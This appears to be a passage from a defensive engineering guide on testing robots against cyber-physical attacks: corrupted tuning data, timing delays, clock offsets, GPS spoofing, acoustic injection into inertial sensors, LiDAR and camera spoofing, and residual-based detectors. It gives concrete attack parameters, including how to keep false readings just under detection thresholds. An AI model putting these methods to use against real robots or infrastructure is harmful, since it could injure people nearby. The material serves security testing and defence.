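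An attacker might also reduce stability by corrupting the data engineers use to tune a controller. In *BADControl* (2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues altered such data so that the resulting controller responded too strongly at one chosen frequency. A particular driving manoeuvre or markings on the road could then trigger the fault. Engineers can check for this by moving each joint gently at a range of frequencies and looking for an unexpected peak in its response.

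### Attacks on timing and clocks

In the Chronos study (2021), an ordinary program made a drone lose control by exploiting the memory and other hardware that programs on one computer share. A program that uses this shared hardware heavily can slow the others even if it has no permission to read or change them.

In later work, Li, Wang and colleagues built a tool that finds the most harmful delays (*An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*, 2024). They tested it on a real robotic arm, a small wheeled robot and six simulated systems, including a humanoid. Overloading the computer often did little harm because the robots detected the problem and used their fail-safes. But smaller delays, aimed at particular programs and repeated over several cycles, could push the robots off course without triggering the fail-safes.

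Li and colleagues also examined 241 timing bugs in open-source robot and self-driving software. In about 42% of them, the developers had specified the timing correctly but the system failed to enforce it. The specification was incomplete in 34% and missing or only assumed in 24%. One mapping program, for example, checked that each motion reading fell between two camera images but didn't detect missing readings.

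Delays like these may not affect when commands reach the motor drive. A separate program often sends the commands, so they can keep arriving on schedule even when the program that computes them is using old data. A drive that checks only for missing commands will not detect the problem.

*Butterfly Attack* (2019) describes another way to destabilise a controller through a shared processor, by exploiting the counter-intuitive ways programs can affect each other's timing. In *Who's Afraid of Butterflies?* (2023), Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues identified the weakness behind the attack and showed that established methods for scheduling real-time programs can prevent it. A robot maker can also run the joint controller on a separate processor from the camera software and the VLA.

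Clocks are another target. Computers often synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages and assuming that each direction takes the same time. If an attacker delays only one direction by 100 milliseconds, the clocks will end up 50 milliseconds apart. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to read or change the messages. Attackers may also interfere with the oscillator that drives a clock or the software that keeps time on a device.

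If the example robot is turning at 90 degrees a second and the LiDAR's clock is 50 milliseconds off, the state estimator will combine each scan with a heading that is wrong by 4.5 degrees. An obstacle 5 metres away will then appear about 39 cm from its true position. To limit such errors, the robot can reject sudden clock changes and compare the LiDAR's measurement of the turn with the inertial sensor's. Its safety timers should use a local clock that network messages cannot adjust.

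### When a slow model commands a fast controller

The example robot's VLA makes a decision every 200 milliseconds. If it needs 100 milliseconds to process an image and the robot follows each decision until the next, the average delay is about 200 milliseconds. By the earlier formula, this delay would use up a 45-degree margin at only 0.6 Hz. The figure is rough because a VLA isn't a simple controller, but it shows why the model can't steady a shaking joint even though it can guide the hand towards a cup.

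Between the VLA's decisions, the joint controller sends commands based on the last one. If the VLA stalls, the controller can keep sending these commands on schedule. This is fairly safe if the last decision set a target position, because the arm stops when it gets there. A target speed is more dangerous because the wheels keep turning, and each missed decision can take the robot another 30 cm.

Each decision should therefore include an expiry time and the time when the image it is based on was taken. The example robot could slow down when the image is 300 milliseconds old and begin to stop at 500 milliseconds. The planner also has to smooth the change between decisions, because a sudden jump in the target would make the joint controller command a large torque.

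The Raven II is a useful comparison because its operator makes relatively slow decisions while its joint controllers run 1,000 times a second. Bonaci, Herron and their team delayed the messages in both directions while volunteers used the robot to move rubber blocks. They reported that tasks took about five times as long on average, although their published times for three people work out to nearly seven times as long. Even a delay of about 100 milliseconds more than doubled the time.

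In a second experiment, Bonaci, Yan and colleagues flooded the link with false packets (*Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems*, 2015). They reported that a standard index of performance fell more than tenfold under the heaviest attack, while the average time per movement rose only from 4.8 to 7.0 seconds. The times are probably the better guide, because the index depends on how steeply the time increases with difficulty, which is hard to estimate from six people and four versions of a task.

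The volunteers also got better with practice. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that was not trained on such delays may continue at full speed, so a separate program should enforce the expiry rule.

### Setting the limits and testing them

The engineer should first set torque, speed and position limits in each drive and lock them so that changing them requires a physical switch or key at the robot. The drive's firmware needs the same protection. If the main computer can install unsigned firmware over the CAN bus, an intruder can remove the limits by replacing the firmware.

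The robot also needs a measurement of its motion that doesn't pass through the main computer. On the example robot, a second speed sensor on each wheel could connect directly to the safety controller, which would cut power to the drives if the speed exceeded 1.6 m/s. This would catch overspeed caused by the ordinary encoders reading low, and an intruder on the main computer could not hide it the way Stuxnet hid the centrifuge speeds.

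A watchdog timer stops a motor when valid commands stop arriving. If a command is due every 4 milliseconds and the drive waits until five are missed, a robot at top speed would travel 3 cm in those 20 milliseconds. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but cause more needless stops when electrical noise delays a message. The watchdog should check that each command is new and that its data are recent, because a compromised or stalled program can keep sending messages on time.

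*From bits to atoms* recommends hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, and proposes measuring how quickly they respond. An engineer can measure this with the tests below, starting with the wheels off the ground, the arm at low power and a separate switch to cut the power supply.

| Test on the example robot | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Command a torque, speed and position just beyond each limit | The drive refuses the command or holds the joint at the limit |
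| Try to change a limit with root access to the main computer | The drive keeps the old limit |
| Stop all commands during a movement | The drive begins a controlled stop within 20 milliseconds |
| Delay every command by 4, then 8, then 12 milliseconds | The arm stays steady, or stops before a wobble grows |
| Hold back several commands and release them together | The joint follows the newest one without a sudden rush |
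| Freeze the VLA's output but leave the joint controller running | The robot slows at 300 milliseconds and begins to stop at 500 |
| Shift the LiDAR's clock by 50 milliseconds | The robot detects the mismatch and slows down |
| Overload the main computer from an ordinary user account | Joint commands stay on time and use recent data |

The burst test is based on a weakness that Bonaci and colleagues found in remotely operated robots, which often carry out commands as soon as they arrive. If a batch of messages arrives suddenly after a network delay, the robot's arms can move quickly and jerkily. The researchers recommend limiting the rate at which the robot processes commands, with the limit set high enough that normal operation never reaches it.

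The engineer should repeat the delay tests with the heaviest load the arm will carry and at full reach, because both change how the joint responds. An arm that tolerates 8 milliseconds of delay when empty may oscillate with the same delay when holding a full tray.

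## Testing whether the sensors can be deceived

Limits in the motor drives can hold the example robot to a safe speed, but they can't stop it from driving into someone its LiDAR fails to detect. Light or sound aimed at the right sensor may be enough to cause such a collision, so an engineer has to test how the robot responds to both.

### Why encryption doesn't help

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a number in several steps. In a typical accelerometer, a tiny mass on springs shifts when the chip accelerates, and the shift changes a voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes fast changes, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals to produce digital readings. A computer can encrypt a reading or attach an authentication tag to it only after these steps.

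If a loud tone has already moved the sensor's mass, the reading will be false even though the authentication tag correctly proves that it came from the genuine sensor. Quinonez (2020) concluded that classical security can't address such attacks on self-driving vehicles. Either the sensor has to reject the false signal, or another part of the robot has to detect that the reading is implausible.

Digital protection still helps against attacks that corrupt sensor readings after they have been digitized. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes an experiment in which Jang and colleagues used radio interference to corrupt the link between a drone's inertial sensor and its flight controller. A checksum or tag could expose the damage, but the drone would still have no usable readings and would need another way to stay in the air.

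### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver computes its position from the arrival times of radio signals. These signals travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so small changes in timing move the computed position a long way. Civilian GPS signals are easy to imitate because they are faint, unencrypted and publicly documented.

Todd Humphreys's group at the University of Texas at Austin took control of a drone this way in June 2012. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a transmitter on a hilltop at White Sands Missile Range, about 620 metres from a drone hovering 18 metres above the ground. At first the false signals matched the real ones to within a few metres, so the drone's computed position didn't jump. The researchers then made their signals slightly stronger than the real ones and gradually shifted the timing. When the computed position drifted one way, the autopilot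 flew the drone the other way to compensate.

The researchers could force the drone down by falsifying the vertical speed it received from GPS, even though it measured its height only with an altimeter. Its state estimator used that speed to predict the next height. An engineer who had listed only the altimeter as a source of height would have missed this attack.

According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, nobody had clearly demonstrated such a takeover before. The demonstration was brief, and a safety pilot stood by. To steer the drone precisely, the attackers had to know its true position to within metres at every moment, but crashing it would have been much easier. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a similar transmitter within a year. A cheap signal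 simulator could not take over a receiver as smoothly, but it could disrupt a drone's navigation.

A year later the group tried the attack at sea. The University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) reports that they took a briefcase-sized transmitter aboard a 65-metre yacht and switched it on about 30 miles off the Italian coast. Bhatti and Humphreys write in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that they made the false position drift sideways at 0.5 m/s, which looked like the effect of an ocean current. The captain corrected for the apparent drift, which steered the yacht off its real course. At that rate the error reaches 200 metres in less than seven minutes.

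The researchers later ran the recorded data through a detector that compared GPS with the ship's compass and assumed speed. It did not detect the attack until the yacht was more than 200 metres off course and the drift had increased to 2 m/s. A backup receiver would not have helped, because it would have picked up the same false signals. The transmitter was on the yacht, so the test is better evidence about slow drifts than about how far away an attacker could be.

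Cryptography can help protect satellite signals because the operator controls the transmitter and can sign what it sends. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast signed messages for civilian users. But a signature does not prove that a signal came directly from the satellite. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites Lenhart and colleagues, who recorded genuine signals and relayed them over a long distance with commercial radio equipment. A receiver that picks up relayed signals computes the position of the recording antenna instead of its own, even though every signature is valid.

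A receiver with two antennas can also detect false signals by comparing how each signal reaches the two antennas. Genuine signals arrive from many parts of the sky, while a single transmitter's false signals all arrive from one direction. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this method promising for ships, where the extra size and cost matter less than on a small drone. An outdoor delivery robot also has room for two antennas. The example robot has no satellite receiver, and the G1's parts list doesn't include one, so neither robot needs this test.

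### Inertial sensors

A gyroscope chip contains a vibrating mass that moves sideways when the chip turns. Like any mass on a spring, it has a natural, or resonant, frequency at which small pushes build up into a large movement. Sound is a rapid change in air pressure, so a tone at that frequency can shake the mass while the chip is still. Accelerometers usually resonate at frequencies people can hear, and gyroscopes often resonate just above that range.

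The robot might seem safe because its body can't shake 19,000 times a second, so software could ignore anything that fast. Sampling defeats this idea through an effect called aliasing. Suppose the mass vibrates at 19,010 Hz and the converter takes 1,000 samples a second. Between one sample and the next, the mass completes 19.01 cycles. The 19 whole cycles leave no trace in the samples, and each sample catches the vibration a hundredth of a cycle later than the one before. After 100 samples, or a tenth of a second, the readings have gone through one full cycle:

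apparent frequency = 19,010 − 19 × 1,000 = 10 Hz.

A robot's body can rock at 10 Hz, so software can no longer use frequency to distinguish the false movement from a real one. The filter has to remove the vibration before the converter samples it.

#### From crashing a drone to steering a device

For the 2015 paper *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 gyroscope models with an ordinary loudspeaker 10 cm away. Seven resonated, and on one of them the spread of the readings grew 31-fold. They then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and attached a small speaker to each, 10 cm from the sensor. One drone fell in all 20 trials, as its motor commands swung between their highest and lowest values. The other kept flying because its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, where a compass also measured the heading.

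They calculated the attack's range but did not test it in flight. The drone crashed at a sound level of about 108.5 decibels. Sound loses 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, so a source that produces 140 decibels at one metre would still reach that level at

10^((140 − 108.5) / 20) ≈ 38 metres.

The same formula gives only 17 cm for the speaker they used. It also leaves out absorption by the air, which is stronger for ultrasound.

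An attacker can crash a drone with noise alone, but needs a false reading in a chosen direction to steer it. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues showed in *WALNUT* (2017) how sound could produce such readings in accelerometers. They tested 20 models and traced the problem to the filter and the amplifier. In 75% of the models, the filter let the resonant frequency through, and the resulting aliasing allowed them to create false fluctuating readings. In 65%, they could also produce a false constant reading because the vibration was too large for the amplifier.

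An amplifier can shift the average reading by cutting off a signal's peaks on one side. Suppose the mass vibrates strongly enough to produce a signal of ±3 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, but the amplifier cuts off everything above +2 g. The average then drops from zero to about −0.18 g. A later filter removes the vibration and leaves this constant error. On a sensor that a robot uses to find which way is down, 0.18 g looks like a tilt of about 10 degrees.

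Trippel and colleagues used a $5 speaker to make a Fitbit count steps that nobody had taken, at 3,000 an hour. In another test, they played a music file through a phone's own speaker. The sound changed the phone's accelerometer readings, which an app was using to steer a toy car.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, moved on to finished products whose sensor readings they could not see. Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices, and the researchers could steer the response of 17. Aliasing made this harder because it magnifies small changes in the sampling rate. In the earlier example, if the converter speeds up from 1,000 to 1,000.1 samples a second, the apparent frequency drops from 10 to 8.1 Hz. Real converters drift by this much as they warm up, so the researchers watched how the device moved and adjusted the sound accordingly.

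A motionless iPhone 5 half a metre from a 50-watt sound source registered almost three full turns in 25 seconds. Sound also made two self-balancing scooters run their motors in the direction and at the speed the researchers chose, though with the wheels off the ground. A small self-balancing robot called Mitu sped off in the chosen direction. Another, MiP, had a gyroscope that sound didn't affect, but its accelerometer failed under the attack and the robot fell over.

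The maximum distance at which Tu and colleagues saw any effect was 7.8 metres for Mitu and between 0.3 and 2.9 metres for the scooters. To control a device, they needed the sound source to be two to three times closer, an identical device to practise on, and up to a minute to tune the sound by hand. Later attackers may need less time with the target. Gao and Zhang describe KITE, an attack that stays stable despite the frequency drift and works on moving targets and on systems that measure motion around several axes.

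#### Shielding, filtering and randomised sampling

Son and colleagues placed paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam between the speaker and a gyroscope. The materials performed about equally, cutting the effect to 24%, 16% and 60% of its original size on the three axes. If the effect is proportional to the sound pressure, a reduction to 24% would shorten the calculated 38-metre range to about 9 metres. Son and colleagues also cite a claim that an inch of foam blocks about 120 decibels, but their own results correspond to a reduction of only 4 to 16 decibels. A robot maker should measure the shielding on the finished robot and check the sensor's temperature, because foam traps heat.

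Researchers expected an iPhone 5S to resist the attack because of its compact case, but three years later Tu and colleagues induced false readings in that model's gyroscope.

The best place to stop the vibration is inside the sensor. Trippel and colleagues recommend an amplifier with enough range for the largest vibration and a filter that blocks the resonant frequency before sampling. A robot maker can't change the inside of a chip but can choose one that performs well in these tests.

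For sensors already in use, Trippel and colleagues tested two software defences against the fluctuating readings. The first averages pairs of samples taken half a vibration apart. Between the two samples, the mass moves from one side to an equal distance on the other, so the false signal cancels. At 5,000 Hz the samples are only 0.1 milliseconds apart, too short a time for a robot's real movement to change much.

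The second defence takes samples at slightly random times. This breaks the regular pattern that aliasing depends on and turns the slow false movement into random noise, which averaging reduces. Averaging 100 samples cuts the noise to about a tenth, but at 1,000 samples a second it also delays the reading by about 50 milliseconds. The arm controller in the earlier example became unstable with an extra 12.5 milliseconds of delay, so a balancing robot could not use that much averaging. With 10 samples the delay is under 5 milliseconds, but about a third of the noise remains.

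Both methods require the robot's software to control when the converter takes each sample. Many digital sensors handle the sampling inside the chip, so the chip's manufacturer would have to add the defence. Neither method addresses a constant error from an overloaded amplifier.

Software can try to repair corrupted readings. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces the false signal from the sensor through the flight software to the motors and presents a way to recover. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, the system uses a neural network trained to remove noise. A robot maker would need to retrain such a network, since a walking robot's normal vibrations differ from a drone's.

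### LiDAR

A LiDAR calculates distance from the return time of each laser pulse:

distance = speed of light × time / 2.

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives 10 nanoseconds late places a point 1.5 metres too far away. An attacker with a fast light detector and a laser can wait for the sensor's pulse and fire back a false one. The sensor cannot distinguish its own pulses from false ones unless the maker has built in a way to do so.

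In 2019 Cao and colleagues used false echoes against the object-detection model in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. When they simply added points in front of the car, the model didn't recognise them as an obstacle. They then searched for arrangements of points that it would recognise as one, and succeeded about 75% of the time. They used simulation to study the effect on driving.

Most early experiments used one LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-16. In 2024 Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs and found that some newer ones were much harder to fool with false obstacles. Some fire their pulses at slightly random times, so an attacker can't predict when an echo should arrive. Others give their pulses a pattern and reject echoes without it.

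These defences gave less protection against a cruder attack that hides a real obstacle. The attacker floods the sensor with rapid pulses, which displace the genuine points until the software no longer recognises the obstacle. The attacker doesn't need to place any single point accurately.

Sato and colleagues tested this attack on a moving car in a study published in 2025. Their equipment tracked the car's LiDAR and kept the laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. With the car driving at 60 km/h, they hid an obstacle with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres from it, which was the car's braking distance. They also adapted the attack to sensors with patterned pulses by using knowledge of when the target scans each direction.

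The example robot moves at less than a tenth of that car's speed, so it would be easier to keep in the beam. But it can also stop much sooner. If it needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², its stopping distance from top speed is

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 1 metre.

An attacker would have to keep the obstacle hidden until the robot was about a metre away. By then the obstacle or the person may block the beam.

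This attack is easier to notice indoors, where nearly every pulse should hit a wall or furniture. Outdoors, missing points are normal because many pulses go into the sky and never return. An indoor robot can therefore slow down when part of the scan goes blank or its points scatter at random, though glass and very dark surfaces will cause some false alarms.

Systems that combine LiDAR with cameras can still be deceived. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes an attack in which Hallyburton and colleagues used false LiDAR points to compromise all eight widely used detection programs they tested, including some that also used camera images. Cao and colleagues later fooled both sensors with a 3D-printed object, which needs no laser or electronics, according to the same survey.

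An intruder on the robot's network may not need a laser either. In DejaVu, another study in the survey, delaying LiDAR data by a single frame cut accuracy by 88.5% in a program that combined it with camera data. This attack happens after the sensor has digitised its readings, so authenticated timestamps would help expose it.

### Cameras

An attacker can disturb a camera's lens, its image sensor or the cable behind it. Ma and colleagues describe an experiment for each.

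Jia and colleagues used sound to move a camera's lens. Many cameras detect shaking with a motion sensor and move the lens to compensate. A tone that creates false motion readings makes the stabiliser move the lens while the camera is still, which blurs the image and can make an object detector miss objects. Turning off the stabiliser removes this risk. A shorter exposure also helps, because the lens moves less during each picture.

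Köhler and colleagues shone a laser at a camera's image sensor. Many cheap sensors have a rolling shutter, which starts exposing the rows of a picture one after another. Suppose a camera has 1,000 rows, starts a new row every 20 microseconds, and exposes each for a millisecond. A one-millisecond flash then reaches about 100 rows and leaves a bright band covering a tenth of the picture. The researchers used such bands to disrupt object detection at random. Yan and colleagues similarly produced coloured stripes that interfered with a program for recognising traffic lights.

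A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so a flash brightens the whole frame, which software can easily discard. A continuous bright laser can still blind this type of sensor. The RealSense camera on Unitree's G1 uses a global shutter for depth and a rolling shutter for colour, so testing one does not cover the other.

Jiang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to disrupt the signal that carries the picture from the image sensor to the processor. As with motor wiring, the remedy is a short, shielded cable and a checksum that lets the computer reject a damaged picture. The robot must then treat the rejected picture as missing, because if it gives the VLA the last good picture again, the model will act on an old scene.

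An attacker using a laser needs a clear line of sight to the lens and has to keep the laser aimed as the robot turns its head or body. Sound and radio interference need less precise aim but fade with distance. All of these attacks damage the picture. Signs and patterned objects mislead the model that interprets the picture without damaging the picture itself, so the model needs separate tests.

### Wheel, joint and force sensors

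Many cars measure wheel speed with a magnetic sensor that counts the teeth of a metal ring as they pass. In 2013 Shoukry and colleagues put a small electromagnet next to such a sensor and gave the anti-lock brakes a false speed reading, as Son and colleagues recount. The attacker needs brief physical access to the vehicle to place the device inside the wheel housing.

Robot encoders often work on a similar principle. A small magnet turns with the shaft, and a chip with Hall sensors, which respond to magnetic fields, measures its angle. Al Faruque's *Cyber-Physical Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Systems* lists Hall sensors among the parts that an outside field can deceive, and gives an example from equipment that feeds power into an electricity grid. A strong magnet against a robot's knee or elbow might shift the measured angle in the same way, and the joint controller would respond with unwanted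 torque. A steel cover around the encoder weakens outside fields, and an optical encoder, which reads marks on a disc, doesn't respond to them.

Researchers have studied force and touch sensors less. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists 30 defences for sensors that measure motion and position. Of these, 17 protect satellite receivers and 6 protect inertial sensors, but none protects an encoder, a force sensor or a touch sensor.

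Experiments on other equipment suggest testing the wire between a force sensor and its amplifier, which often carries very small voltages. Son and colleagues cite work by Kune and colleagues, who used radio interference to add a false signal to similar wiring in heart implants. The false signal could stop a pacemaker from pacing or make a defibrillator deliver a shock. Interference on a gripper's wiring might make the gripper squeeze too hard or let go. Placing the amplifier and converter next to the force sensor leaves less wire to pick up interference.

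Pressure sensors can also resonate. Al Faruque describes an attack on the sensors used to keep air from leaking out of hospital isolation rooms, in which a phone played music containing the sensors' resonant frequency. Some robot fingertips measure touch as pressure in a small sealed chamber, and they might be vulnerable too.

### What changes on a robot

In most of these experiments, the attacker was closer to the sensor than a stranger would normally get to a drone or car. A robot in a shop, hospital or home passes within a metre of people all day, so the attacks' short range protects it much less. Walls do, however, block attacks from far away.

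Some attackers may be able to lure a robot towards them. Al Faruque describes drones that use a camera to follow a person. A pattern printed on an umbrella made a commercial drone fly so close to the person holding the umbrella that someone could catch the drone or attack its sensors. A robot that follows people or comes when called might be just as easy to lure.

The sound source may even be inside the robot. The phone in Trippel's experiment disturbed its own accelerometer, and many robots have loudspeakers to talk. An intruder who can play sounds through the speaker doesn't have to be near the robot. The maker can filter the inertial sensor's resonant frequencies out of the speaker's output, preferably in a circuit that software cannot change, and mount the sensor away from the speaker.

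A robot's movement can make an attack harder or easier. Movement makes the sensor harder to aim at, and vibration from the robot's motors and footsteps may hide a weak false signal. But a designer who expects strong vibration may set the software to tolerate large fluctuations, which would let larger false signals through.

False gyroscope readings can send even a wheeled robot off course. In one of Tu's experiments, a motionless phone registered an average turn of 0.26 radians per second. If the example robot's gyroscope gave the same false reading and the wheels fully corrected for it, the robot would be 19 cm off a straight path after one second at top speed and 76 cm after two. That is enough to leave a corridor lane or hit a door frame.

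A legged robot has less time to react. If a humanoid is modelled as a stick balanced on its end, with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground, an uncorrected lean of 1 degree would grow to about 21 degrees in one second. The robot has to detect the lean and respond within a fraction of that second. It relies mainly on its inertial sensor for this, so even a sensor that outputs only noise could cause a fall.

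The self-balancing machines in Tu's experiments are useful evidence because, like humanoids, they use inertial sensors to stay upright. They are weaker evidence of how a humanoid would behave, since it can take a step, use its arms and sense the ground through its joints. The G1 also has a second inertial sensor in its head, and an attacker might have to disturb both at once. Only a test on the complete robot, hanging from a safety harness, can show how a particular model would respond.

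### Attacks outside the laboratory

Bhatti and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious satellite spoofing when they wrote about the yacht. Such spoofing has since become common near war zones. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and airline staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024. One transmitter can reach every receiver over a wide area, and armed forces have a strong reason to use one against drones.

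Documented attacks on other sensors are much rarer. The clearest example comes from a 2018 report, which Yoffe, Oren and Oren cite, about Chinese university students who had to walk at least 10,000 steps a day. Some of them used devices that made the motion sensors in their own phones count extra steps, which required no knowledge of resonance.

The example suggests that people who work beside a robot may be more likely to interfere with its sensors than a stranger with a laser. Most industrial robot users in the earlier survey had customised the safety measures. A worker who is tired of a robot slowing down near people could cover a scanner with tape or hold a magnet against an encoder, so the engineer should also test for that.

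The lack of other reports may have several causes. Attackers who want to control a robot have had easier options, such as a shared Bluetooth key. Sensor attacks require equipment, practice and physical presence, and often affect only one machine at a time. They also leave little evidence. A robot that falls over because of an ultrasonic tone may look like one with a faulty gyroscope, especially if it doesn't store the raw readings. We therefore can't tell from the number of reports how often such attacks happen.

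For most robots, this justifies closing the network routes before testing the sensors. The order should change for a robot that carries valuables, guards a building or works among strangers, because someone nearby may have a reason to stop or blind it.

### A test plan for the example robot

The engineer should test the LiDAR first because the robot depends on it to avoid people and an attacker can reach it from the greatest distance, except on a legged robot, where the inertial sensor should come first. The thresholds in the table are examples, and the right values depend on where the robot works.

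| Sensor | Test | What to record | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Aim false pulses at it while the robot drives towards a foam obstacle | Where the obstacle disappears from the scan and reappears, and when braking starts | The robot has not begun to brake a metre from the obstacle |
| Inertial sensor | Play tones while the robot stands still, then while it drives straight | Sound level at the body, raw readings, estimated heading and wheel commands | The robot moves from rest, or strays more than 10 cm without slowing down |
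| Camera | Flash lights at the lens and apply interference to the cable | Raw pictures, their timestamps and the age of the picture behind each decision | The robot keeps its speed after 300 milliseconds without a usable picture |
| Wheel encoders | Hold a magnet against each housing with the wheels off the ground | Encoder speed and the speed from the separate safety sensor | The wheels exceed 1.6 m/s and the safety controller leaves the power on |
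| Joint encoders and gripper | Apply a magnet, then radio interference, with the arm at low power | Joint angles and grip force, measured with outside instruments | The hand moves more than 1 cm or the grip exceeds its force limit |

A false sensor reading doesn't always make a robot fail. One of Son's two drones kept flying although sound disturbed its gyroscope. The engineer has to trace the false reading through the state estimator to the motors, which means recording every stage against the same clock. An outside camera or tracking system should measure the robot's actual movement, because the robot's own position estimate may be wrong.

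A sensor that shows no resonance in a test may still be vulnerable. Five of the gyroscopes that showed none in Son's experiments had resonant frequencies listed in their data sheets. The researchers had raised the tone's frequency in steps of 100 Hz, later 50 Hz, and may have skipped over a narrow resonance. They also stopped at 30 kHz, and some of the listed frequencies were higher. A test should use small steps and continue beyond the highest frequency on the data sheet. It should also include several copies of the sensor, because twelve gyroscopes of one model all resonated in the same range but not equally strongly.

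The number of trials matters too. If an attack fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 failed attempts in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. An engineer can't run that many trials at every distance and volume, so it makes sense to find the worst conditions first and repeat the test there.

The engineer should also raise the strength of the signal gradually and note when the robot first responds. This threshold is more useful than a pass alone because the engineer can compare it with the output of equipment an attacker might bring. If the robot first responds to sound at 105 decibels, a device that produces 125 decibels at one metre could affect it from about 10 metres away, ignoring absorption and echoes.

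These tests can hurt people or disrupt other equipment. Sound above 110 decibels can damage hearing, even at frequencies that are hard to notice, and an invisible infrared laser can injure an eye before the person blinks. Most countries ban broadcasting false satellite signals, so testing a robot's satellite receiver requires a shielded room or a cable to its antenna socket. A specialist laboratory may be the better choice for the laser and radio tests.

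The engineer should repeat the relevant tests whenever the maker changes a sensor, its mounting or the cover around it. Two gyroscopes can have the same size, price and accuracy but resonate at different frequencies, so a purchasing department that swaps one for the other has no reason to suspect that the old test results no longer apply.

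## Detecting false readings with a model of the robot's motion

An attacker can use sound or light to change what a sensor reports, but the robot's motion still depends on its weight, its motors and the commands it receives. A program that has those commands and a model of the motion can predict the next reading. If the real reading is far from the prediction, the sensor may be faulty or an attacker may be changing its readings.

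### From a prediction to an alarm

The prediction starts from the robot's state, the list of quantities that describe its motion, such as position and speed. In each cycle the state estimator calculates

x = A × (last estimate) + B × u

r = y − C × x

new estimate = x + K × r.

In these equations, x is the predicted state, u is the list of commands, and y is the list of sensor readings. A describes how the state changes in one cycle without commands, B describes the effect of the commands, and C converts a state into the readings it should produce. The difference r is called the residual. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the readings. Engineers usually choose K with a Kalman filter, which weighs the expected errors in the model against those in the sensors. When the state has several quantities, A, B, C and K are matrices.

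Suppose the example robot tracks only its position along a corridor, 10 times a second, with a gain of 0.1. It was at 10.00 m and is driving at 1.5 m/s, so it should now be at 10.15 m. Its LiDAR measures 10.17 m, so the residual is 2 cm. The new estimate is 10.15 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 10.152 m.

Residuals are almost never zero, because sensors are noisy and floors are uneven. The detector needs a rule for deciding when they are too large. Assume that this robot's residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that each is independent of the last.

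A threshold test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit. With a 5 cm limit, noise alone would cause a false alarm about once every 1.7 million readings, or every two days.

A chi-square test combines several residuals by dividing each one by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. Ten normal residuals give a total of about 10. A threshold of 42.7, checked once a second, would again give a false alarm about every two days. When the residuals come from several sensors, the test also accounts for how their errors vary together.

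A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + |r| − allowance).

The allowance has to be larger than the average size of a normal residual, which is about 0.8 cm here, so that the total keeps falling back to zero. With an allowance of 1.2 cm and an alarm threshold of 9 cm, false alarms would be at least as rare as with the other two tests.

### How far an attacker can go without an alarm

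An attacker who controls the LiDAR reading and knows that the robot tolerates a 5 cm residual can always hold the reading 5 cm ahead of the predicted position, so the threshold test never raises an alarm. Each update then moves the estimate 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 cm too far forward. With 10 updates a second, the error grows by 5 cm a second, or 3 m a minute.

The other tests reduce the error because they respond to small residuals that persist.

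| Test on the example robot | Largest residual the attacker can keep up | Error after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5 cm | 5 cm | 3 m |
| Chi-square over 10 readings | 2.1 cm | 1.2 m |
| CUSUM with an allowance of 1.2 cm | 1.2 cm | 0.7 m |

This comparison follows Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues' *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They argued that a detection rate means little against an attacker who knows the detector, because that attacker will always choose an attack the detector misses. They proposed measuring how much damage an undetected attacker can do per minute and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. The better detector is the one that allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

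Researchers tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant. A CUSUM detected all of their first, crude attacks on the plant's acid pump. They then designed attacks to stay just below the alarm level. These could make the water acidic enough to damage the filters in less than 3 minutes when the detector used the simpler models of the plant, but took more than 5 minutes when it used the most detailed model.

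In another part of the plant, the attacker reported a falsely low water level to make a tank overflow. A threshold test could prevent the overflow only with a limit so tight that false alarms were very frequent. A CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Staff at a water plant could tolerate that rate, but a delivery robot that stopped several times a day would annoy its owner. Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues reviewed used the threshold test.

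The corridor example is simpler than a real attack. The attacker has to know the robot's current estimate to within about a centimetre and replace the reading completely, since any remaining noise would sometimes push the residual over the limit. To shift a LiDAR position, the attacker also has to shift the apparent place of every wall consistently, which is much easier for an intruder in the software than for someone with a laser. On a real robot, the gain changes with conditions, and other sensors contribute to the estimate.

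Those other sensors help most when the robot is standing still. If the LiDAR position drifts forward at 5 cm a second while the wheels aren't turning, the two readings conflict. At top speed, the same drift is only 3% of the robot's speed, a difference that a worn tyre or a slightly slippery floor could explain.

### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

Power companies have used residuals to find faulty meters since at least 1970. A control centre collects far more measurements than it needs to work out the state of the grid, so a broken meter's readings are usually inconsistent with the rest. In 2009 Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker can make several false measurements consistent with one another, and they gave a fuller account in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011).

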